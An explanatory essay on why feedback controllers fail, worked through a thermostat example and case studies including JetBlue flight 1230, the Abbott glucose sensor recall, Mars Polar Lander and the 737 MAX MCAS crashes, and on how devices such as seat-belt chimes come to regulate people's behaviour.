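# Why control devices fail, and how they come to control people without anyone intending it

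## What a control device is, and what it means to control something

A control device, or controller, is a machine or part of a machine that measures a quantity, compares it with a target and acts to bring the quantity closer to the target. A room thermostat does this with temperature, and a car's cruise control does it with speed. The centrifugal governor of the 1780s, an example in Åström and Murray's draft textbook on feedback (2006), kept a steam engine's speed roughly constant under changing loads by closing the throttle as the engine sped up. Most control devices today are software running on small processors inside other products. Some, such as the systems that recommend videos or goods, take their measurements from people.

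Engineers have studied for decades how control devices fail. These devices can also change what the people around them do, sometimes so regularly that the devices end up regulating the people too. The same few terms describe both problems, and a thermostat can illustrate nearly all of them.

### A thermostat, step by step

A room is at 17 degrees Celsius, the air outside is at 9, and the thermostat is set to 20. The room is the *plant*, which is what engineers call whatever a device controls. The thermometer inside the thermostat is the *sensor*, 20 degrees is the *set point*, and the difference between the set point and the reading is the *error*, here 3 degrees. A *control rule* turns the error into a command, and the heater is the *actuator*, which carries out the command. Anything else that changes the temperature is a *disturbance*, such as cold coming through the wall or an open window.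 *Perceptual Control Theory* (Powers, Abbott and colleagues, 2011) gives the number of people in the room as another example.

Suppose the control rule is proportional, so that twice the error brings twice the heat. Every ten minutes, the heater warms the room by half a degree for each degree of error, and the room loses through the wall a twentieth of the difference between inside and outside. (These figures are invented and simplified.) In the first ten minutes the room gains 1.5 degrees from the heater and loses 0.4 through the wall, which leaves it at 18.1. The error is now smaller, so the heater adds less heat in the next ten minutes.

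| Minutes | Room (°C) | Error | Heat added in next 10 min | Heat lost in next 10 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.0 | 3.0 | 1.50 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 18.1 | 1.9 | 0.95 | 0.46 |
| 20 | 18.6 | 1.4 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| 30 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Eventually | 19.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The heating changes the next measurement and the measurement changes the next burst of heating. That circle is the *feedback loop*.

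The room settles at 19 degrees and never reaches 20. A proportional rule produces heat only while there is an error, and this room always needs some heat, so some error has to remain. Åström and Murray describe the usual remedy, adding a term that keeps growing as long as the error lasts. Engineers call this integral action, and it removes the leftover error if the temperature settles. Simple thermostats use a cruder rule, full heat below the set point and none above it, which keeps the room close to the target but makes the temperature constantly swing a little.

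*Gain* is how strongly the controller responds to a given error. Doubling it in this room, to one degree of heat per degree of error, would bring the resting temperature up to about 19.5. Powers and colleagues put the general relation into one equation. They write G for the loop gain, the total effect of an error once it has gone round the loop. In this room a constant error of one degree would in the end hold the temperature 10 degrees above the outdoor air, so G is 10, and

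room temperature = G/(1 + G) × set point + 1/(1 + G) × outdoor temperature.

Ten elevenths of 20 plus one eleventh of 9 is 19, as in the table. As G increases, the room's temperature gets closer to the set point and the weather affects it less.

### Open loops, process models and delay

If the thermostat is replaced with a heater fixed at the output the room needed, half a degree every ten minutes, the room stays at 19 degrees, as it did with the thermostat, for as long as it is 9 degrees outside. When the outdoor temperature falls to −2, the room with the fixed heater cools over some hours to 8 degrees, while the room with the thermostat drops only to 18. The fixed heater is an example of *open-loop* control, in which the action does not depend on the result, as it does in *closed-loop* control such as the thermostat's.

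An open loop can do better if the device measures the disturbance, for instance with a thermometer on the outside wall that turns up the heater when the weather turns cold. Åström and Murray call this feedforward. It can act before the room has cooled, whereas feedback can act only once there is an error. But feedforward depends heavily on the *process model*, meaning what the controller assumes about the state and behaviour of the plant, such as how fast the wall loses heat and how much warmth the heater gives. If those assumptions are wrong, the correction will be the wrong size or come at the wrong time, and an open loop cannot detect the mistake.

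Every controller relies on some process model. Even a bare thermostat has one, though it is little more than the assumption that heating makes the room warmer. People who use control devices have process models too. Someone who turns the dial to 30 to warm a cold room faster is right if the heater is the proportional kind described above, but wrong if it is the on-off kind, which would run at full power anyway.

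*Delay* can make the temperature swing. Suppose the sensor reports the temperature from ten minutes ago. After the first ten minutes the room is at 18.1, but the thermostat still reads 17 and adds another 1.5 degrees. The room climbs to about 19.6 before it sinks back towards 19. A radiator that stays hot after the valve closes has much the same effect, so a good thermostat, as Åström and Murray note, switches the heating off a little before the room reaches the set point. With enough gain and delay, the swings grow instead of dying away.

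### What "embedded" adds

An embedded control system is a controller built into a larger machine or service, where it usually runs without the user's attention. When Chrysler introduced cruise control in 1958, drivers could feel the feedback loop working as the car slowed at the start of a hill, gradually recovered its speed, and overshot slightly at the top. Åström and Murray think that this kind of experience taught the public to trust feedback systems. The electronic engine controls that followed in the 1970s, under pressure from emissions standards, gave drivers nothing similar to observe. Early versions broke down often enough to annoy customers, and drivers could forget about the controls only after manufacturers had made them reliable.

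The National Research Council's *Embedded, Everywhere* (2001) predicted that many networked embedded computers would run unattended, or under people with little technical training, so designers could not count on an operator to step in when something failed. It also predicted that people would interact with these computers "often without realizing it". This is now a fair description of an ordinary building or phone. As a result, a fault in an embedded controller can persist for a long time before anyone looks, and a person can adapt to a controller without knowing that it is there.

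### When a device controls a person

Powers and colleagues define control roughly as keeping a variable in a predetermined state despite disturbances. A thermostat controls the temperature in this sense, but it only affects the gas bill, since it will carry on exactly as before if the price of gas doubles. Powers and colleagues derive a test from the definition, which is to disturb a variable that might be under control and see whether anything resists. They describe an experiment in which researchers played the sound of rushing water from a loudspeaker near some beavers. The beavers piled mud on the loudspeaker, which is evidence that beavers control the sound of running water. If they had ignored the sound, the hypothesis would have failed.

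The test guards against an easy mistake. When the outdoor temperature fell from 9 degrees to −2 in the example above, the heater's output doubled and the room moved by one degree. An observer who watched only the weather and the heater would conclude that the device responds to the weather, although it has no outdoor sensor. Powers and colleagues call this the behavioural illusion. What a controller controls shows up in whatever stays nearly still, and the things that move most are often the means. (They go on to argue that all behaviour is control of this kind, which is a far larger claim. The test does not need it.)

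The plant in a control loop can be people as well as a room. *On Social Machines for Algorithmic Regulation* (Cristianini and Scantamburlo, 2019) describes the engineer's version of the loop, with its sensors, set point and actuators, and then applies it to people. The sensor becomes a record of what someone does, and the actuator becomes the power to raise or lower that person's score, and with it their rewards. The paper calls some of this control "soft" because it makes an action more likely without forcing it. Some of these systems have no fixed set point and instead push a quantity, such as sales or clicks, as high as possible.

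Putting these pieces together gives a working test. A device controls a person by feedback when:

1. it senses the person's behaviour;
2. its action changes that behaviour;
3. the change serves the quantity that the device holds steady or raises;
4. it acts to correct the behaviour when the person departs from it.

The test is silent on wants and intentions, and whether control requires them is a matter of dispute.

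Many things shape behaviour without controlling it. A roadside poster about seat belts may *influence* some drivers to buckle up, but it has no sensor and stays the same even if every driver ignores it. People also *adjust* to devices that do not respond to them. *Where Are the Missing Masses?* (Latour, 1992) describes a door with a spring so strong that it slams shut behind whoever comes through. Regulars learn to pass quickly and keep their distance from one another, while visitors get bloody noses. People learn to walk differently because of the door, but its spring acts the same way on everyone.

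A thermostat that an employer has locked at 18 degrees is a similar case. The staff put on jumpers, and this change in their behaviour may even suit the employer, but they have only adjusted to a fixed device. Its sensor measures the air temperature, which would be the same if they sat there cold without jumpers. If one of them then brings in a fan heater strong enough to warm the room by 5.5 degrees on its own, the thermostat turns the radiators down, and at a loop gain of 10 the room warms by only half a degree. She may well take the heater home again. This comes close to controlling her, because the device has counteracted what she did. But the device controls the room's temperature, and her heater is a disturbance to it, just as a sunny afternoon would be. The thermostat corrects the temperature whether she gives up or not.

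The answer changes if the employer fits cheap contact switches to the windows and has the heating shut off whenever a window is open. Someone opens a window, the room gets cold, she closes it, and the heating comes back on. Now the device senses what she does, the cold changes what she does, the new rule is meant to keep the windows closed, and the heating stops again if she reopens the window. This makes her part of the control loop, but only if she minds the cold. The device does not control a colleague who prefers fresh air and wears a coat, so whether a device passes the test can depend on the person as well as on the design.

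The seat-belt chime in a car is a purer form of the same arrangement. The driver is the plant, a switch that registers the belt is the sensor, a fastened belt is the set point, and an unpleasant noise is the actuator. Latour reports that he normally lasts ten seconds before he swears and puts the belt on. One morning, in a bad mood, he held out for twenty before giving in. His mood was a disturbance, and the loop overcame it. This is one sociologist's anecdote, told for effect, but it shows all the parts working.

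How long the noise lasts turns out to matter a good deal. Under a rule that NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, published in January 2025, Motor1's *Buckle Up* reports, a first chime has to sound for at least 30 seconds after the car starts, or until the front-seat occupants buckle up. A second chime, once the car is moving, continues until the belt is fastened. A chime that stops after 30 seconds corrects only those drivers whose patience is shorter than that; past that point the loop is open. The chime that continues has no such gap. (NHTSA (2026) has since amended the rule and put back the dates for compliance. Its estimate that the new warnings, including those for rear seats, NHTSA gives as about 50 lives saved a year, and it is a forecast.)

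Latour also describes two ways out of the loop. He had his mechanic disconnect the sensor so that he could drive unbelted without the chime. Engineers then produced a belt that straps the driver in automatically when the door closes. This belt achieves more than the chime did, but it does not control the driver's behaviour in the sense of the test, because it fastens itself and leaves the driver nothing to do.

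An easier way to silence the chime is to fasten the belt behind one's back. The switch closes and the noise stops, but the driver is no safer, even though every component has worked as designed. Somebody intended both the chime and the employer's window switches to change what people do, but the four conditions do not require that intention. We can therefore ask of any control device why it fails at the task its designers gave it, and why it may control what people do when nobody intended it to.

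## False readings and corrupted computation

Fastening a seat belt behind the driver's back silences the chime by giving it a false reading. A controller gets information about the plant only through its sensor, so it keeps the reading, rather than the plant itself, near the set point. When the reading is wrong, even a working controller corrects for an error that does not exist. It responds as strongly as it would to a real error, because the control rule uses only the size of the measured error.

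### Four sensor faults in one room

In the room from the earlier example, the set point is still 20 degrees, the air outside is 9 degrees, and only the sensor is faulty.

| Sensor | Heat added per 10 min, in the end | Room temperature, in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.50 | 19.0 |
| Stuck at 17 | 1.50 | 39.0 |
| Biased, reads 2 degrees low | 0.59 | 20.8 |
| Noisy, jumps by up to 1 degree either way | anywhere from 0 to 1.00 | about 19 |
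| Delayed by ten minutes | 0.50 | 19.0, after a peak of 19.6 |

A *stuck* sensor opens the loop. If it sticks at 17 degrees while the room is warming up, the error stays at 3 degrees and the heater never reduces its output. This room would warm to 39 degrees, where it loses heat through the wall as fast as the heater supplies it. If the sensor stuck at 20, the room would cool to 9.

A *biased* sensor does less damage but is harder to catch. Here the room's temperature shifts by ten elevenths of the bias, the same fraction by which it follows a change in the set point. A higher gain raises that fraction, so it makes a false reading more harmful even as it reduces the effect of the weather. The display settles at 18.8 degrees, where an accurate thermostat would show 19.0, and only a second thermometer would reveal that the room is 2 degrees warmer than displayed.

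*Noise* mostly harms the heater. If the reading jumps every few seconds, the heat jumps between zero and double what the room needs, but the bursts average out in the room's temperature. With a *delayed* sensor, the heater reduces its heat too late, as in the earlier example.

Like the thermostat, people can act on readings from a biased instrument. An Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that an instrument failure had probably made the helicopter's pilots think they were flying 100 feet lower than they really were, according to KIOS's *NTSB blames 'deep' systemic failures for deadly midair collision near Washington, D.C* (2026). The helicopter route left at most 75 feet between helicopters and landing aircraft. The board named no single cause, and its chair most harshly criticized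 the regulator that had allowed the route.

### JetBlue flight 1230

A correct reading from a working sensor can also become corrupted inside the controller. Airbus believes this happened on 30 October 2025 to JetBlue flight 1230, an A320 flying from Cancún to Newark.

According to the NTSB's preliminary report, reproduced in *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026), the aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air and clear weather when its nose dropped and it lost about 100 feet. Of the 124 people aboard, 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa. The drop was small for that height, but its suddenness caused the injuries. *The Mysterious Case of the JetBlue Flight That Went Into Free Fall* (Wise, 2026) describes a service cart pinning a flight attendant against the ceiling until the aircraft levelled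 out about five seconds later.

Flight recorder data showed that the forces in the cabin matched a movement of the elevator, the tail surface that pitches the nose up or down, so the wind had not pushed the aircraft down. The autopilot was on throughout, so no pilot had done it either. Two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs) can command the elevator; as Wise explains, one does so while the other monitors it, ready to take over. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* quotes JetBlue's service report, in which the airline's technical staff traced the pitch-down to ELAC 2. But investigators found no defect in the sensors, and an examination at Thales, which makes the computers, found no physical damage.

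*Single Event Upset*, by the Belgian solar monitoring centre SIDC, describes how Airbus ran possible causes through a simulator coupled to real aircraft components and ruled out all but one. The remaining explanation was that a particle of radiation had flipped a bit in the computer's memory. Computers store numbers as strings of ones and zeros, and the size of the error depends on which digit changes. Wise gives the examples of a 46 that becomes 62 and a zero that becomes 256. A wrong number like this would have led the ELAC to compute that the nose was dangerously high and command it down. On this account, the other ELAC then took over and levelled the aircraft.

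On 28 November Airbus sent airlines an alert, *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), about a vulnerability in one type of ELAC running software version L104 "in case of exposure to solar flares". At worst, the fault could move the elevator far enough to overload the aircraft's structure. Earlier versions did not have this vulnerability, so Airbus told airlines to go back to the previous one, L103+, before the next flight. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) made this compulsory the same day with an emergency directive.

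The recall covered about 6,000 aircraft. Most needed only the older software, though Kammel and Philip (2025), citing unnamed sources, reported in *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* that about 1,000 older jets would need new hardware. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) allowed only three hours and $255 of labour for each of about 550 American aircraft. According to SIDC, fewer than 100 jets worldwide still needed the fix by 1 December.

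The elevator movement, the engaged autopilot, the small loss of height and the injuries are established. The flipped bit is an inference, and no inspection could have confirmed it, because the corrupted value vanished from memory once the computer returned to normal. The part about the sun is doubtful. SIDC points out that no burst of solar protons was under way on 30 October, which makes a cosmic ray from outside the solar system the likelier source. (A strong solar storm did arrive, but twelve days later.)

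The authorities have claimed less than Airbus about the cause. The NTSB's preliminary report mentions a concern with the ELAC's software design as a "possible contributing factor". EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency directive in July 2026, describes a malfunction of the computer in the same words and does not mention radiation. The NTSB had not issued a final report when Wise wrote in August 2026.

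### A glucose sensor that reads low

People with diabetes are usually the controllers in a loop that regulates their blood glucose. Food raises their glucose, insulin lowers it, and many of them wear a sensor that measures it continuously.

In November 2025 Abbott told customers to throw away certain FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors. The sensors gave falsely low glucose readings, and Abbott had traced the fault to one production line, according to the company's press release, reported in NTD's *7 Deaths Potentially Linked to Faulty Glucose Sensors*. HealthDay's *Millions of Abbott Glucose Sensors Recalled After Faulty Readings Linked to Deaths* reports that about 3 million sensors were involved.

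A glucose sensor that reads low has the same kind of fault as the biased thermometer, but the consequences are worse. A patient who sees a low reading will sensibly eat carbohydrates or skip or delay insulin, which raises a glucose level that may already be too high. By 7 January 2026, Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries, up from 736 in mid-November, and seven deaths associated with the fault, according to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in its *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*. These reports don't establish that the fault caused the harm, or how many of these patients would have come to harm anyway. The FDA nevertheless put the recall in its most serious class.

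Some of these sensors also work with connected insulin devices. A pump that adjusts its own dose would respond to a falsely low reading by giving less insulin, without the patient deciding anything. The FDA gives no separate figure for injuries among users of these devices.

### Redundancy and voting

The FDA advises patients to use a blood glucose meter whenever their sensor's readings do not match their symptoms. The meter provides *redundancy*, a second means of doing the same job, which engineers also build into controllers. A controller with one sensor has nothing to compare its readings against. The Boeing 737 MAX software, for example, pushed the plane's nose down based on a single sensor. If a controller has two sensors, a disagreement shows that one of them is wrong but not which. If it has three, it can use the two that agree.

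Dewi Daniels, an engineer who has worked on safety-critical software for nearly 45 years, describes the standard arrangement in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (2026). Three channels make the same calculation, and a *voter* passes on the answer that at least two share. The same method works inside a single computer. For the landing gear of the Airbus A380, his team kept three copies of every critical value, one with its ones and zeros swapped, so that the software could detect a corrupted copy and restore it from another.

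Voting should easily handle a flipped bit, since a particle hits one channel and leaves the others alone, so the A320 recall surprised safety engineers. In *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?* (Daniels, 2025), an exchange on their mailing list, Peter Ladkin wrote that people were astonished because the developers had got the protection right, developed the system further, and then got it wrong. Daniels suspects that L104 added a function that the other channel did not cross-check and whose data had too little protection, but he calls this a guess. Airbus lists L104 as part of a package called "Safety Beyond Standard", so a safety improvement may well have introduced the weakness.

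How much voting helps depends on whether the channels fail separately. Suppose that each channel fails with probability 1 in 10,000 in any given hour, and that the system fails when two of the three do so in the same hour. There are three possible pairs, which gives

3 × (1/10,000)² = 3 in 100 million per hour.

(The chance of all three failing independently is too small to matter.) This is more than 3,000 times better than one channel alone. Now suppose that 5 per cent of a channel's failures have a cause that strikes all the channels together. Engineers call these *common-cause failures*, and voting cannot help, because there is no sound majority left. The shared part alone comes to

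0.05 × 1/10,000 = 5 in a million per hour,

which is nearly 170 times the figure for independent failures. For a fleet of 6,000 aircraft, each flying ten hours a day, the first figure means about two failures in three years. The second means about 110 a year.

| Design | System failures per million hours, all independent | System failures per million hours, 5% shared |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 100 | 100 |
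| Two of three must work | 0.03 | 5.03 |
| Three of five must work | 0.00001 | 5.00 |

The last row shows that two extra channels make independent failures thousands of times rarer but barely reduce the total. If 5 per cent of a channel's failures are shared, no number of identical channels can make the system more than 20 times as reliable as one. The designer would have to cut the share from 5 per cent to 0.03 per cent to make shared failures as rare as independent ones in the three-channel design. The figures are invented, and nobody knows the true share for a new design in advance.

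Shared causes of failure are common. Ice crystals probably blocked several of the airspeed probes on Air France 447 at about the same time in 2009. Two glucose sensors from Abbott's faulty production line could give the same wrong reading, so a blood glucose meter is a better check because it is a different instrument. Software is a shared cause almost by definition, since identical channels run identical code. Airbus had mechanics change both ELACs on each affected aircraft because both would have had the same gap in L104's defences.

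### Faults in the redundancy itself

The parts that compare the channels, choose between them and switch from one to another can also fail. In the example above, a voter that failed once in a million hours would cause more than 30 times as many system failures as independent channel failures would. The voter's rules are also hard to write. Working sensors never agree exactly, so a designer has to decide how far apart two readings may be, and for how long, before the system rejects one. Tighter limits reject more bad data but also more working sensors. Some faulty units send different values to different channels, so the channels no longer vote on the same data. Engineers call these Byzantine faults, and Ladkin notes in the same exchange that resolving them with certainty takes a great deal of computation.

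The JetBlue case may have involved such trouble. An early notice from the BEA, the French accident investigator, *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, says that the pitch-down "likely occurred during an ELAC switchover". If so, the handover from one computer to the other may have helped cause the pitch-down as well as correct it. But this is one line from the first days of the inquiry, and the NTSB did not repeat it in its preliminary report.

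The evidence from Qantas flight 72 is much firmer. On 7 October 2008, the Airbus A330 pitched down violently over the Indian Ocean, injuring more than 100 passengers. SIDC summarises the findings of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, which investigated for three years and considered a flipped bit extremely unlikely. One of the aircraft's three air data units was sending brief false spikes in the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The flight computers could compare it with the other two units, but two spikes about 1.2 seconds apart still got through the software meant to filter them out, and the computers pushed the nose down to prevent a stall that was not happening. The bureau blamed both the faulty unit and a design limitation in the software, and Airbus later rewrote how the software processes the angle of attack.

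## Devices that follow a wrong specification

On Qantas flight 72, the flight computers did harm only after a faulty unit sent them false data. Other controllers do harm when nothing is broken, because their *specification*, the written statement of what a device must do and when, is wrong.

*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a day when the car ferries of coastal Washington state came to a standstill. A local rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off. Cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so the devices had disabled the rental cars by the time they reached port, and the ferries had to wait for enough tow trucks. The devices worked as specified, but the condition the company used to detect theft was also met on every ferry crossing.

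Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks such cases expose a flaw in her own profession. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she argues that in systems full of software, parts that all meet their requirements can still combine to cause an accident. She says engineers usually assume that accidents come from failed components, and so can be prevented by making components reliable or planning for their failure. She accepts this assumption for the fairly simple electromechanical machines of the past.

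### Written and intended conditions

NASA lost contact with its Mars Polar Lander in December 1999, shortly before it was due to touch down. Its descent engines had to stop the moment it landed, which very sensitive sensors in the legs would detect. But the legs also jolted those sensors when they unfolded, well above the ground. Leveson and Thomas write that engineers expected this, but that the software requirements did not include it, perhaps because the software was not supposed to be running at that stage. The programmers had started it early to even out the load on the processor. The software therefore registered the jolt as a landing and shut off the engines 40 metres up.

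*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) describes a lander crash of this kind as a control loop. Vibration in the legs produces a false touchdown signal, which makes the controller's process model wrong, and the controller gives a command that would have been correct on the ground. The real lander sent no data during its descent, so this is only the most probable explanation of its loss.

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, and its software did not immediately detect that it was on the runway. Thrust reversers and ground spoilers, the panels that destroy a wing's lift, are dangerous in the air, so Airbus had the software block them until it detected a landing. The spoilers could deploy only if each main landing gear leg carried 6.3 tonnes or the wheels were turning faster than 72 knots. The reversers required the weight, whatever the wheel speed. The crew expected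 a crosswind and touched down on the right leg first, and the left followed about nine seconds later. Meanwhile the wheels slid on the water without spinning up, so neither condition was met. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway into an embankment, and two people died. The Polish investigators listed the crew's decisions first among the causes, since the aircraft had come in fast and with a tailwind, but they also named the braking logic.

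Leveson and Thomas describe a similar accident in Moscow in 2012. A Tupolev touched down softly in a crosswind, and the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not close, so the thrust reversers stayed shut. The pilots assumed that the reversers had opened and applied high engine power to stop sooner. This pushed the aircraft forward, and it hit a highway embankment.

In all these cases the designers cared about whether the craft had landed, but had to specify something a device could measure, such as a jolt, a weight or a wheel speed. On an ordinary landing the measurement correctly indicates that the craft has landed, so a test under those conditions will not reveal that the two can differ.

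### Accidents as inadequate control

Leveson's accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a control problem. A safe system keeps to certain constraints, such as a minimum distance between aircraft, and an accident means that the controllers responsible did not enforce one of them. Controllers include software and pilots, as well as airlines, manufacturers and regulators, each of which gives instructions to the level below and gets reports back. Control may be inadequate because a part is broken, a process model is wrong or a requirement is missing.

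A controller can act unsafely in four ways. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture slides *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)* illustrate them with a chemical reactor. A computer controls two valves. One lets in a catalyst, which starts a reaction that gives off heat, and the other lets in cooling water.

- **A necessary command is missing.** The computer does not open the water valve while the catalyst is flowing.
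- **The command itself is unsafe.** The computer opens the catalyst valve while the water valve is shut.
- **The command comes too early or too late.** The computer opens the water valve, but too many seconds after the catalyst valve.
- **The command stops too soon or goes on too long.** The computer stops opening the water valve before it is fully open.

None of these requires a fault in the computer or the valves. The opposite of each is also a safety requirement. For example, the computer must open the water valve whenever the catalyst valve is open.

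System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, is the method that Leveson and her colleagues built on this list. It has four steps.

1. The analysts name the *losses* they want to prevent, such as deaths or a failed mission, and the *hazards* that could lead to them. A hazard is a state of the system that will cause a loss if the surroundings are bad enough. For a nuclear plant, Leveson and Thomas explain, the release of radioactive material is a hazard. The wind that carries it to a town is not, because the plant's engineers have no control over the wind.
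2. They draw the *control structure*, which shows who or what commands whom and what feedback comes back.
3. They take each command in turn and ask when it would be unsafe in any of the four ways. The answer has to state the context, because "opens the catalyst valve" is unsafe only while the water is off.
4. They work out *causal scenarios*, which explain why a controller might give an unsafe command, or why someone or something might fail to carry out a safe one.

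An analyst who follows these steps starts from what must not happen and works back to the parts. A brake failure, for instance, appears in step 4 as one of several possible causes, alongside a working brake that gets no command. It does not count as a hazard in step 1.

### The 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea about 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people aboard, according to the ATSB's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain involving Boeing 737*. The fullest account is the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee.

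The 737 MAX had larger engines than its predecessor. Boeing's tests and analysis suggested that they would make the control column feel lighter at a high angle of attack, as the aircraft approached a stall, which the certification rules did not allow. Boeing also wanted the new aircraft to handle so much like the old one that pilots would need no simulator training. Boeing therefore changed the aerodynamics and added a software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS.

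MCAS worked only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up. If the measured angle of attack rose above a threshold, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. When the reading fell again, MCAS returned the stabilizer to its earlier position. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with the electric trim switches on their control columns, but this also reset MCAS, which moved the stabilizer again if the reading was still high five seconds later. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight.

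The day before the crash, an engineer in Denpasar had replaced the aircraft's left sensor. The replacement read about 21 degrees too high, most likely because a repair company had miscalibrated it the year before, and KNKT could not establish that the engineer had tested it properly after installing it. That evening's flight to Jakarta had the same problem that flight 610 had the next day. The crew took 3 minutes and 40 seconds, during which MCAS activated 12 times, to cut the power to the stabilizer's motor, and then trimmed by hand. They landed safely, but the captain did not log the stall warning, which had continued throughout the flight, or the stabilizer's movement.

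The next morning, MCAS again took its readings from the left sensor. The captain of flight 610 kept the aircraft under control by repeatedly trimming the nose back up, then handed the controls to the first officer without describing what he had been doing. The next MCAS activation took the trim from 5.4 units to 3.4, where one unit is one degree of stabilizer. The first officer's correction brought it back only to 3.6. By the end he was pulling on the column with a force of 103 pounds, when the regulations allow no more than 75 even for a short time, and the aircraft was still descending.

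### How the error built up

Boeing first limited MCAS to 0.6 degrees of stabilizer movement. After flight tests showed that low-speed handling needed more, it raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, out of a physical maximum of 4.2 degrees nose-down. KNKT gives the speed as 0.81 degrees in three seconds, so the original 0.6 degrees takes a little over two seconds and 2.5 degrees takes more than nine.

Repetition made the larger limit much more dangerous. Suppose the stabilizer starts level, MCAS moves it by the full limit each time, and the pilots undo four fifths of each movement, a proportion invented for this example. With the 0.6-degree limit, 0.12 degrees remain after each round, and the stabilizer reaches its stop on the 31st activation. With the 2.5-degree limit, half a degree remains, and it reaches the stop on the fifth. In both cases, the column becomes too heavy to hold before then. If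 a false reading never falls below the threshold, MCAS behaves like the integral action described earlier, adding more correction for as long as the error lasts.

Boeing's engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated MCAS activation. They judged it no worse than a single activation because they assumed that pilots would trim out each movement completely. Following guidance from the FAA, the US regulator, Boeing also assumed that pilots would respond within three seconds. The captain did pull back on the column less than two seconds into the first activation, but he did not use the trim switches until the stabilizer had been moving for 10 seconds. On the second activation, he took 8 seconds to use them. KNKT points out that the pilots were reacting to the weight of the column and had no way to know that MCAS was causing it.

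Boeing had proposed in 2016 to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA had agreed. Boeing argued that MCAS ran automatically in the background and that existing procedures covered any trouble with it. The existing procedure was for a runaway stabilizer, one that keeps moving on its own. With MCAS, the stabilizer moved for a few seconds, responded to the pilots' switches and then stayed still for five seconds, so it did not look much like a runaway.

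### The analysis applied to MCAS

The losses are the aircraft and the lives of those aboard, and the hazard is that the aircraft flies too close to the ground. In the control structure, the sensor sends readings to MCAS, and MCAS and the pilots can both move the stabilizer, so their commands can conflict. Boeing and the FAA are above them and decide what MCAS may do and what pilots learn about it. The analysis examines the command "move the stabilizer nose-down".

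| Kind of unsafe action | For MCAS |
|---|---|
| Missing | No nose-down movement when the angle of attack really is too high |
| Given when unsafe | Nose-down movement when the angle of attack is normal |
| Mistimed | A new movement five seconds after the pilots trim, before they have fully recovered |
| Too long or too short | Movement that goes on past the point where pilots can hold the nose up with the column |

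The last three of these happened on flight 610, and several causal scenarios lead to them. MCAS had no second reading to check the false one against. Its rule for each activation ignored how far the stabilizer had already moved. The pilots' process model left out MCAS because nobody had told them about it. They also had no feedback that the two sensors disagreed. The design included a warning for this, but a software error meant that it worked only on aircraft with an optional display. About 20 per cent of airlines had bought the display, and Lion Air was not one of them. Boeing had found the error in 2017 and concluded that it did not affect safety.

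In Step 4, analysts also look for reasons a safe command might have no effect. Pulling back on the column of a 737 normally interrupts any nose-down movement of the stabilizer. Boeing had to disable this interruption while MCAS was active, because MCAS is meant to work against a pilot who is pulling the nose up.

A second 737 MAX, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, crashed on 10 March 2019 with 157 people aboard after another angle-of-attack sensor failed, and the FAA grounded the type three days later. Boeing's redesign matches the table closely. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more, it acts only once each time the angle of attack rises, and it can never move the stabilizer further than pilots can counteract with the column. Boeing says these changes will prevent the conditions of the Lion Air accident from recurring. However, MCAS will also stay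 off when one sensor is wrong and the nose really is too high. The redesign accepts the failure in the first row of the table to avoid the one in the second, which is reasonable as long as the pilots get a warning and know how to fly without MCAS.

The crash is a less clear example of Leveson's claim than the ferries are, because a component was faulty and KNKT lists nine contributing factors, including the repair, the incomplete log entry and the crew's handling of the emergency. But engineers expect sensors to fail occasionally. MCAS followed its specification, given the reading it had, and that specification allowed one bad sensor to endanger the aircraft.

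### Comparisons with older methods

Engineers mostly look for such dangers with two older methods. In a *fault tree*, the analyst starts with an unwanted event and works down through the combinations of failures that could produce it. In *failure modes and effects analysis* (FMEA), the analyst goes through the parts one by one and asks what happens if each fails. Both may miss dangers that arise when nothing fails. A presentation from INCOSE, a professional society for systems engineers, illustrates this with two overlapping circles, one for scenarios in which something fails and one for unsafe scenarios. Fault trees cover the overlap, while STPA also covers the unsafe scenarios in which nothing fails.

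Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison, analysts who used STPA found all the scenarios that the older methods had found and many more, at a much lower cost. They also report that in some cases the design had already suffered an accident that the analysts knew nothing about, and only those using STPA found its cause. That is the most persuasive kind of test, but Leveson and Thomas are describing their own method, and for evidence they refer readers to presentations at MIT's workshops on it.

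Other researchers have found a smaller advantage. In a controlled experiment by Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), 21 students analysed three safety-critical systems, and STPA was more effective than fault trees or FMEA at producing software safety requirements. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2019) applied FMEA to a car's collision avoidance system that had already been analysed with STPA, and concluded that the two methods gave similar results, though FMEA did better on component failures and STPA on software errors. An experiment with students and a single case study are not conclusive, but they suggest that "all of these and many more" is too strong as a general rule.

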